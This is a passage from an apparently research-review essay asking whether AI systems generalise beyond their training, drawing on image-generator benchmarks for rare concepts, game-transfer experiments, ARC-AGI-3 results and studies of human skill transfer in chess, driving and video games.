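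| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with RADIANCE | 63.1 | 55.0 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ELLA | 33.1 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with R2F | 90.0 | 82.5 | 64.4 | 81.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with RADIANCE | 97.5 | 89.4 | 63.1 | 84.7 |

RADIANCE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score by nearly nine points without retraining it. The original generator made the reference pictures, so it could already draw the object and the attribute. The improvement doesn't come from the generator alone, because IP-Adapter and CLIP had their own training, but much of the difficulty must have been in balancing the object and the attribute.

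The three-point lead over R2F is less secure, because it amounts to about ten pictures out of 320 and the judge was an AI model, which can be unreliable on individual pictures. Ni and colleagues also used RareBench to examine the timing of their method, which could give it a slight advantage. On a separate set of more ordinary combinations, RADIANCE scored 75.9, unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 74.2 and R2F scored 72.4, so changing the prompt can do some harm when a request isn't rare. RADIANCE took 9.3 seconds per picture, about two seconds longer than the other two.

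When a prompt asks for several unusual objects, the model can merge them. A request for a horned elephant and a hairy frog, for example, can produce one animal with features of both. To prevent this, Ni and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first few steps, until the model has laid out separate objects, and then feed the objects' reference pictures to different layers of the network. On RareBench's prompts with several objects, the full method scored 76.0, compared with 62.7 without the delay and 71.0 without the separation into layers.

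RareBench tests combinations assumed to be rare in the training data, such as hairy frogs and striped rocks, but nobody counted how often they appear there. The assumption is reasonable for most of them, but without counts the benchmark can't show how performance changes as a combination becomes more common.

### Combinations that training never included

Experimenters who make their own training pictures can control how often each subject and combination appears. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size. Each feature had two options, which made eight combinations, and the models trained on four of them. The four might be a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one feature: a large red triangle, a large blue circle and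 a small red circle.

The models learned to draw combinations they had never seen, starting with those closest to the training examples. They learned to draw a small blue circle, which differs in one feature from two of the training objects, before a small blue triangle, which differs from every training object in at least two features.

The ability to combine features could also seem to appear suddenly, although the models had been improving steadily. A picture is right only if every feature is right. If a model gets each of three features right half the time, and its errors are independent, 12.5% of its pictures are fully right. If it gets each feature right 90% of the time, 73% are fully right, and at 99%, 97% are. A test that counts only perfect pictures would therefore show almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise.

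The models still needed considerably more training steps to use a feature in new combinations when that feature was less common in training. But a model can produce a combination missing from its training data if training covers the parts well and varies them separately. This is the combinatorial interpolation that Kirk and colleagues describe. However, shape, colour and size are easy to separate, and every picture had an accurate label. Hair on a frog has to follow the animal's body, and web captions may not mention it.

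### Captions, text encoders and filters

A model learns little about the word "banku" from a picture of the dish captioned only "lunch in Accra". Bohacek and colleagues note that many LAION captions are closer to product descriptions than to the prompts people write, and they attribute some of the largest differences in their study to vague or inaccurate captions. Udandarao and colleagues also found many training pictures that didn't match their captions. Rege and colleagues counted names in captions, a method that includes mismatched pictures and misses pictures that show the artefact without naming it. Both errors probably weaken the correlation between rarity and failure, so poor captions could make rarity look less important than it is.

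Poor captions could equally make rarity look more important than it is, if obscure subjects tend to have worse captions than famous ones. A model might then draw an obscure subject badly even after training on plenty of pictures of it. Poor captions may also explain failures with negation. Every model that Teotia and colleagues tested tended to put pillows on a bed when asked for one without pillows. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so even many pictures of bare beds might not teach a model what "without pillows" means.

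The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image network, also matters. ELLA raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on RareBench from 33.9 to 51.3, more than RADIANCE did with the same generator, and doubled the score for relations between objects. This suggests that the older model often drew the wrong thing because its encoder represented the prompt poorly. However, ELLA also involved additional training on captioned pictures, which could explain some of the gain, and the score for unusual properties fell by 22 points. The score for the unmodified model also comes from an earlier study.

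Literal readings of names are further evidence of this. Asked for *Stanza dell'Amore Coniugale*, an Italian fresco whose name means "room of conjugal love", a generator drew two lovers about to kiss. The image matched the meaning of the words but not the painting. A better text encoder alone wouldn't fix this, because the model would also need to have learned what the fresco looks like.

Filtering the training data is less of a rival to rarity as an explanation, because removing pictures makes their subjects rarer, but it does make the counts harder to interpret. Rege and colleagues had to use a re-released version of Stable Diffusion 1.5's data, from which the publishers had removed illegal material, so their counts may differ slightly from what the model trained on. Some models also filter requests. In the same study, DALL-E 3 produced only 34% of the requested pictures of people, because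 its safety filter blocked the rest. Counting these refusals as bad pictures would make the model look unable to draw people it may draw well.

### A training run that would separate the causes

Rare subjects differ from common ones in many ways besides frequency. They may have more complicated shapes, more obscure names and worse captions, and judges may know less about them. A correlation between frequency and failure can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of these other differences, even if every count is exact.

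An experiment could separate them by assigning frequencies at random. Researchers would choose 120 subjects with at least 10,000 training pictures each, then delete pictures until 30 subjects had 10 left, 30 had 100, 30 had 1,000 and 30 had 10,000. About 333,000 pictures of these subjects would remain, less than 3% of a collection the size of CC12M. Teotia and colleagues' experiment shows that training a generator on a collection of that size is practical.

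The researchers would then train several models from scratch, changing the assignments each time so that every subject was rare in one run and common in another. If the models drew a subject better whenever it was common, its shape or name could not explain the difference. The size of the improvement would also show whether each tenfold increase in training pictures brings the same gain.

Further runs would keep the counts fixed and either replace the web captions with accurate descriptions or use a different text encoder. Each test should include prompts that name the subject and prompts that describe its appearance. If a model could draw a subject from its description but not from its name, it would have learned to draw the right parts without learning what the name referred to.

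The same method would work for combinations. Researchers could delete every striped umbrella from one training set and every spotted umbrella from another, while keeping plenty of umbrellas, stripes and spots in both. If each model drew its missing combination as well as the model trained on it did, the combination would not need to appear in training.

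## Whether training on more variety removes the failures

Developers can often repair a known weakness by adding examples of it to the training data. If the coverage explanation is right, a system trained on many variations should also do better on variations that were not in its training data. KataGo, which trained on boards from 9x9 to 19x19, still plays strongly at 25x25, and MVAdapt, which trained on 27 vehicles, drove unseen ones far better than a network trained on only one car. But each system was tested on the same task it had trained on. A harder test is to train a network on one or more games and then have it play a different one.

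### Atari games made easier

Programs trained on only one version of a game show how bad the problem is without variety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested programs that had trained on ordinary Atari games for 200 million frames each. They altered the games, mostly to make them easier, by overwriting values in the console's memory. They stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. In Frostbite, the game Lake and colleagues used in their argument about DQN, they lined up the ice floes and stopped them moving.

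On 15 altered games, most programs did much worse than on the originals. The most robust of those that learned from the screen image, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. People who were not professional players practised each original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 more. Their scores rose on 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player constantly, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. (The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134.)

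The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and programs. Blüml and colleagues chose alterations that had hurt most of the programs and that they expected people to handle well. People also played the altered version last, after the most practice. They could learn from their mistakes as they played, whereas the programs had stopped learning. But none of this explains why the programs lost so much on easier games. The drop in their scores probably understates the transfer gap, since a program trained with stationary cars should score higher than one that has to dodge moving ones.

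Pong shows how this can happen. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with its paddle, so a program can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that programs rely on this clue and play worse when it disappears. In training, the ball and the opponent's paddle always moved together, like weight and wheelbase in the driving example, so the programs could not learn which one mattered.

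Training against opponents that move in different ways might have fixed this, but none of the programs were trained that way. The researchers have made more than 224 variations of 33 games, so someone could train a program on some of them and test it on the rest. Changing a program's design might also help. SCoBots, which receives a list of objects instead of an image and chooses moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games after training only on the originals.

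### One board game as preparation for another

Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network for 20 hours on each of 39 variants of nine board games, and on each of several other games. They then moved the networks between games. For each pairing, the moved network played 300 games against the network trained on the new game. The moved network's score measures the transfer gap directly, with 50% meaning no gap. Finally, they fine-tuned each moved network on the new game for another 20 hours and repeated the match.

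| Trained on | Moved to | Wins without further training (%) | Wins after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 9x9 | Hex 11x11 | 56.3 | 73.0 |
| Hex 11x11 | Hex 9x9 | 30.3 | 71.0 |
| Hex 11x11 | Hex 13x13 | 100 | 100 |
| Hex 13x13 | Hex 11x11 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Hex 11x11 | Misère Hex 11x11 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0 | 36.0 |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 36.7 | 95.0 |
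| Diagonal Hex 13x13 | Hex 13x13 | 0 | 0 |

Moving a network to a larger board seems to work far better than moving it to a smaller one, likely because games on large boards take longer, so the specialists there completed less training in their 20 hours. Gao and colleagues found the opposite in Hex, probably because the 13x13 network was weak.

The same applies to the 97% for Minishogi, which is shogi on a 5x5 board. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game in which each player has one type of piece, also won 53% of its games against the Shogi specialist without further training. That network can't have been good at shogi, so the specialist can't have been either. A longer-trained specialist might have beaten the Minishogi network easily.

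In Misère Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses. The 11x11 Hex network lost every game, but it has no input for the goal, so the losses are weak evidence about what it had learned. After fine-tuning, it won 98% of its games against the specialist, presumably because knowing how to connect helps in avoiding a connection.

Fine-tuned networks had 40 hours of training in total and their opponents only 20, so some of their wins may come from the extra time. Network size mattered too. When the researchers made the sizes equal, the fine-tuned Minishogi network's win rate at Shogi fell from 87% to 65%. The losses are therefore more informative than the wins. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal connections count. Even after fine-tuning, the network trained on it at 13x13 lost every 13x13 game of ordinary Hex to a specialist with half as much training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the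 rules for connecting may differ too much. Draws are also common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, which could have left the network with misleading estimates of who was winning.

Transfer worked better between games that share a goal. After fine-tuning, networks transferred from one game about making a line of pieces to another mostly matched or beat the specialists. But each network had trained on only one game before transfer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on several games would have prepared it better for a new one. That could be tested with the method in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, 2023), which can transfer networks between any two games in a library of over 1,000.

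### Four games in one network

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a single network with 2.7 billion parameters that DeepMind trained to play chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. MAV is designed like a language model but was trained only on written game positions, and conventional engines supplied the value of each move. A command at the start of the input specifies which game to play.

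The table gives its Elo ratings with and without a search like AlphaZero's. In each game, zero is the rating of a simple search that evaluates positions by playing random moves until the game ends. Ratings in different games are not comparable.

| Game | Network alone | With search | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1367 | 1707 | 2,000 |
| Chess960 | 1278 | 1602 | 2,000 |
| Connect Four | 98 | 499 | 1,000 |
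| Hex | 713 | 1048 | 500 |

On a scale tied to published Stockfish ratings, search raised the network's chess rating from 2923 to 3209. The second figure is less reliable because the scale assumes fast games, and MAV's search is too slow for them. Search added the most at Connect Four, where the network alone was barely better than the simple search and would score about 64% against it. Part of the improvement at Connect Four and Hex may come from a better way of reading the network's estimates, which the search used and the network alone did not. At chess, that method added 50 points.

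For the chess games, the network could also predict the position after each move, so its search didn't need a separate program for the rules. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play, the network still chose a legal move 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% on ordinary puzzles. Its knowledge of the rules carried over well to strange positions, as Mészáros and colleagues also found with a smaller network. This test didn't measure whether the moves were good.

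Results at Chess960 give a rough idea of how much the extra variety helped. An earlier DeepMind network by Ruoss and colleagues was rated about level with MAV at ordinary chess, 1370 to 1367, but 70 points behind at Chess960, a gap that means MAV would score about 60% against it. Schultz and colleagues think this may be because MAV had trained on Chess960. The two networks also differ in other ways, so a version of MAV trained without Chess960 would be a better comparison.

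All four games in these results were in MAV's training data. Most positions between moves 20 and 50 of its chess games were new to it, but it had trained on chess, so this was interpolation. The results show that one network can learn several games well, but not whether training on three of them would prepare it for the fourth. Testing that would have required leaving one game out of the training data.

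### A narrow skill that needs broad training

Variety can also help a system learn a skill that is in the training data. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial example from parity, the odd-or-even count that makes Nim hard for networks. Each input is a row of 64 binary digits with four switches in front. Each switch stands for its own set of four digits, and the network has to discover which ones. The answer is the parity of a switch's four digits if only that switch is on, and the parity of all 16 digits if all four switches are on.

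Some networks trained only on the 16-digit task. Others trained on an equal mix of that task and the four small ones.

| Training | Networks that learned the 16-digit task within two billion examples |
|---|---|
| 16-digit task only | 0 of 40 |
| 16-digit task and the four small tasks | 27 of 40 |

The second group had used only a fifth of its examples for the 16-digit task, and the networks that learned it usually needed no more than 200 million examples in all. Because parity gives so few partial clues, the number of possible sets of digits matters. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small parities can combine their results to get the 16-digit answer. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to work in stages, learned the task in 19 of 40 runs, and did so much more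 slowly.

The extra tasks helped because they were parts of the harder one, so this result isn't evidence that practice at unrelated tasks would help. Practice on easier cases may not be enough either. Zhou and Riis's network played seven-pile Nim badly even though every game of Nim passes through simple positions near the end. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text.

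They also tried to remove one of the two skills a network had learned by cutting as many neurons as they could while keeping the other skill. A little retraining often recovered some of the removed skill, so the two evidently shared some neurons, though how much they shared varied between networks. In tests on handwritten digits and language models, they found tentative evidence that cutting down a broad network gave a better narrow one than training a small network from scratch. Broad training may therefore help even a developer who wants a system for one task.

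### Games without instructions

Large language models have the most varied training of any networks, and ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's ARC, tests them on unfamiliar games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one.

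The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder, and their designers deliberately gave them different mechanics from the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

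A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as a person gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

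At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get about that score by finishing only the first of five levels in every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as a person. The blogger ddxgz, in *gap between human frontier models*, cites lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July 2026, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people needed. It could also have reached a similar score by matching people on the first four of five levels and never finishing the last.

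The scoring makes this progress look more sudden than it was. If a model used to take ten times as many actions as a person and now takes twice as many, it has become five times as efficient, but its score has risen 25-fold, from 1% to 25%. Most of the rise must still reflect real improvement, because Opus 4.6 failed at nearly everything and Astra solved a large part of the test.

### The same model in two harnesses

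Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees at each turn and what is kept from earlier turns. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models and compares them by their scores in it. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what earlier material the model can still see.

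The network was the same both times, so a lack of learned skill can't explain the 37-point difference between the scores. This is good evidence for the explanation based on encoding and design. A person who forgot half of what they had tried in a new game would also waste many moves.

A harness can add skill of its own, though. In early tests, researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but still scored 0% on a different one, because the harness contained a strategy that suited some games and not others. Later, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a purpose-built system called Tycho with a self-reported score of 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. That score is weak evidence of how Tycho would do on new games, because anyone can study the public ones, and the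 foundation's own demonstration program gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence because it comes from private games, and a strategy that worked for only a few of them would not be enough to reach that score. It is fair to count OpenAI's context features as part of the system if OpenAI built them for long tasks in general, but some of the credit belongs to its engineers if it adjusted them to games like these.

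### General ability or practice on similar games

The case for general ability rests on how the foundation made the games. It keeps the test games hidden, and ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden set. The designers avoided similarities to existing video games and to each other's work. They checked whether one short program could solve two of their games, which would suggest the two were too alike. They also rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. A model that scores well must have worked out dozens of unfamiliar games from a small number of moves, which is roughly what Lake and colleagues and Marcus thought such systems could not do.

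The objection is that the model may have practised on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC. While solving a puzzle written in numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a checker accepts. With enough repetition, the model could train on so many puzzles that any new one would closely resemble one it had already seen. Games suit this method because the program always records whether the player has won.

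ARC-AGI-3's private games are further from its public ones, which makes such practice less useful but not useless. The public games show the grid, the controls and how levels build on each other, and the foundation's paper gives the design rules behind the rest. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for its test, but it cannot directly see what a company trained a model on. The models of early 2026 scored almost nothing, which also suggests that broad training alone was not enough. The change by July could have come from better reasoning, targeted practice or both.

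If Astra did practise on thousands of invented games, it would still have gone on to play dozens of games it had never seen, made by people who were trying to surprise it. The coverage explanation predicts this, and it goes well beyond any transfer Soemers and colleagues found between pairs of board games. Chollet could reply that this is still local generalisation if the practice games were similar enough to each other.

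A developer could settle this by training two copies of a model, one with invented grid games and one without, and testing both on the private set. If the copy without them did nearly as well, the skill would have to come from broader training. Both copies could then play new games in another format, such as text or three dimensions. If practice on grid games helped there too, it would have taught the model something that applies beyond them.

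## Whether people carry skill over any better

If human experts lose about as much skill as programs do when a task changes, Leela's defeats with three queens a side may reflect a limit shared by all learners. Psychologists have spent decades gathering evidence on how well human skill carries over, much of it from chess players.

### What a chess master remembers

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They showed each player a position for five seconds, then asked the player to reproduce it on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

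Their explanation is that strong players remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, as single items. Short-term memory has room for about five items, so a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing four or five in each. In a further test with nine positions from master games, the master recognised four. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those and 79% on the other five, so he wasn't simply remembering whole games. His memory worked well on new positions made of familiar groups, but failed when the groups were unfamiliar too.

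Three players are too few to detect a small advantage. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, that would happen less than once in 500 tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon think that random boards contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and that masters spot more of them because they know more groups. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* reports a similar advantage in other fields, with an average correlation of 0.41 between expertise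 and recall.

By this measure, a master's advantage shrinks by about four fifths on a random board. This is a drop in recall, so it isn't directly comparable to the chess transformer's poor play on boards full of knights. A master who can't memorise a strange position can still study it and work out a good move. Masters may also know things that don't depend on familiar patterns. According to the Psychonomic Society's *knowledge is still power*, Lane and Chang argue that a concept such as the "bad bishop", one stuck behind pawns, helps players make sense of many positions that look nothing alike.

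### Chess lessons and mathematics

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). This could be because chess trains a general ability to think, or because clever people are more likely to take it up and stay with it. To find out whether chess causes the difference, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with children who weren't taught.

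Psychologists call a benefit to a loosely related skill far transfer, and a benefit to a closely related one near transfer. They usually measure both in standard deviations:

*g* = [(*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)] / *SD* × [1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)]

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the trained group's average scores before and after the lessons, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the control group's, and *SD* is the standard deviation of scores before the lessons. The last factor is a small correction for the number of participants, *N*. If the trained group improves by 8 points, the control group improves by 5 and *SD* is 15, *g* is about 0.2.

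Sala and Gobet pooled the available studies of chess lessons and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 63% of the control group. The benefit was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy. But most of these studies compared chess with ordinary lessons, and any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher might raise scores. An active control group, which gets some other new activity, helps rule this out, and the only chess study with one found a benefit of 0.10. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern in the other kinds of training they examined.

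| Training | Benefit compared with passive controls | Benefit compared with active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), applied stricter rules for including studies, such as requiring a test before the lessons. Only nine chess studies qualified, and the average benefit fell to 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the three studies with active controls, the average was 0.05.

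*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two of the better-controlled experiments. In one, 233 Italian pupils had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or only their normal lessons. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences could easily be due to chance. The test had only six questions and was very hard for these children, so it could have missed a small benefit. The other experiment compared chess with Go and found no clear benefit either, but it had only one class in each group. Sala and Gobet also describe a British trial that is more convincing because of its size. It compared 1,965 pupils who had chess lessons with 1,900 who didn't, and found no difference in their school examination results a year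 after the lessons ended.

Some researchers dispute the wider conclusion. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed Sala and Gobet's later data on music and found a significant benefit. It argued that Sala and Gobet had separated near and far transfer inconsistently. For chess, at least, the evidence for a lasting benefit to mathematics is weak.

These results suggest that practising one demanding skill doesn't build a general ability to learn, which fits Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. People may still have such an ability, and it could help a child with both chess and mathematics even if neither subject helps with the other. The results also don't show that people generalise as badly as machines, because they concern transfer from chess to mathematics, and the AI systems fail on tasks much closer to the ones they learned.

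People carry over more skill when the tasks are closer. Memory training improved performance on other memory tests by about 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with active controls. *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that the benefit was proportional to how similar the test was to the training. The failures of game programs and driving software mostly involve close tasks, so this near transfer is the relevant comparison.

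### Strong players outside their own openings

Strong chess players specialise in certain openings, which lead to certain kinds of middlegame. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave experts positions from their own openings and from openings they didn't play. The experts had similar overall strength but different specialities, so players outside their speciality could be compared with specialists of similar strength. Most studies of transfer lack this comparison.

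The experts remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. If a standard deviation is 200 Elo points, as chess researchers commonly assume, this gap is not much smaller than the 240 points that the chess transformer lost at Chess960 relative to Stockfish, even though the experts had changed only openings and not the game itself. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the experts' comes from memory tests and set problems and the transformer's from full games. But the experts' results suggest that human chess skill depends partly on the positions a player has practised.

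The experts also examined more moves in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones, and looked less far ahead. AlphaZero's search would do much the same if its network could no longer narrow the choice to a few good moves.

A familiar solution can also keep people from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* describes chess problems with a well-known solution and a better, less familiar one. The well-known solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. Similarly, the chess transformer tends to push its d-pawn in Chess960 regardless of the pieces behind it. However, the strongest experts were the least affected, which counts against the idea that more practice always makes people more rigid.

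### Grandmasters at Chess960

*Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* reports that experts commonly play the first 15 or so moves from memory. Chess960 makes most of that memory useless. Grandmasters' results against each other can't show how much weaker this makes them, because their opponents lose the same help.

Games against a program are more informative. Leela's developers estimated that when Leela starts without a knight, a person needs a rating about 100 points higher for an even match in Chess960 than in standard chess. This means people lose about 100 points in Chess960 if Leela plays both games equally well, or about 150 if Leela itself loses 50. The estimate is rough, and it would overstate people's loss if the missing knight matters less in Chess960, as it may in some shuffled positions.

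Networks that play without search seem to lose more. Besides the 240-point loss, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a small chess transformer playing other bots had a blitz rating of 2054 at standard chess but only 1539 at Chess960. Ratings for the two games come from different pools, so the 515-point difference is only a rough guide. People look ahead, so they should be compared with programs that do too. Laskos put the loss for older Leela networks with search at more than 50 points. On these rough figures, people don't clearly carry their skill over to Chess960 better than such programs do.

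A better test would have grandmasters play both games against the same engine, at the same strength and time limit. The engine should rely mainly on search, so that its own strength changes as little as possible between the two.

### Drivers in unfamiliar cars

Sala and Gobet give driving a different model of car as an everyday example of near transfer. Most drivers can pick up a rental car and drive it away, whereas Oh and Park's network, trained in one sedan, completed only about half of its routes in other vehicles. But managing to drive the rental car doesn't show how much skill a driver loses in the switch. The driver may brake too hard, park badly and leave extra room for several days without crashing.

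The driver also keeps learning. If a long van runs wide on the first bend, the driver turns the wheel further and allows for this on the next bend. A network that has stopped learning could make the same mistake on every bend. People may therefore carry over a quick way of correcting errors more than an accurate idea of how the new vehicle will respond.

To separate immediate transfer from fast adaptation, researchers could record steering corrections, braking and lane position from the first minute in an unfamiliar vehicle. The first few bends would be close to a zero-shot test, and the next hour would show how fast the driver adapts. To measure a transfer gap, researchers would also need to compare these drivers with people who regularly drive that vehicle. The vehicles should also be equally different from the familiar one. Oh and Park's tests included a huge truck, which few car drivers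 would drive well without lessons.

### Video games without familiar cues

People also bring years of other experience to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a simple game in which a character has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure and shortest solution the same. Each version had 120 new players, who were told only which controls to use and asked to finish quickly.

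| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
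| All the visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Without any of the visual cues, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because so many quit, the average of 20 minutes may be too low.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the masked games were simply harder to see by training a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the identity of objects made no significant difference to the program, so the change in the picture alone probably doesn't explain why people slowed down. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional filters treat similar patches in the same way. These averages include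 only the runs that succeeded.

Dubey and colleagues' results show how much a beginner's speed depends on earlier experience. This supports the coverage explanation, because people who look like fast learners have already had a great deal of relevant training. The results don't measure how well skill at one version of the game carries over to another, because the study did not test people who had already mastered the original.

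Earlier experience doesn't obviously explain the whole human advantage. People used about 3,000 actions a minute in the smaller game. At that rate, 20 minutes in the fully masked game would take about 60,000 actions, while the program needed about four million to solve the smaller, easier game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves the character left, but losing either of these cues slowed people less than the full masking did. They finished in about three minutes with the whole screen turned on its side, or with the arrow keys reversed. The reversed keys are the closest test here to a car that responds differently.

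Experience can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test would give people and programs the same practice at the altered task. In Blüml and colleagues' Atari study, only the people could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game. Researchers could let the programs train on it for 15 minutes too, which is 54,000 frames at 60 frames a second, or count only each person's first attempt.

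It is harder to give people and programs the same earlier experience, because researchers can't take away what an adult knows about ladders and falling. Dubey and colleagues instead removed the cues that make this knowledge useful. Another option is to give the program broader experience, as developers of large language models do. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that this can narrow the gap a lot, although the model may have practised on similar games.

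The scores also have to be comparable. The two Lichess ratings that Mészáros and colleagues report for the chess transformer are not, because its opponents differed so much. The best comparison would test everyone against the same opponents and include human and machine specialists in the altered game.

The evidence so far supports only a weak form of the explanation that all learners share these limits. People's chess skill depends heavily on familiar positions, and they may lose about as much strength at Chess960 as a program that searches, so some loss of strength on altered chess needs no explanation specific to AI. But shared limits can't explain failures that people easily avoid. People improved at most of the Atari games that Blüml and colleagues made easier, while many programs lost more than half their scores. A person with a few months' practice at Go might also save a ring of stones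 that KataGo would lose.
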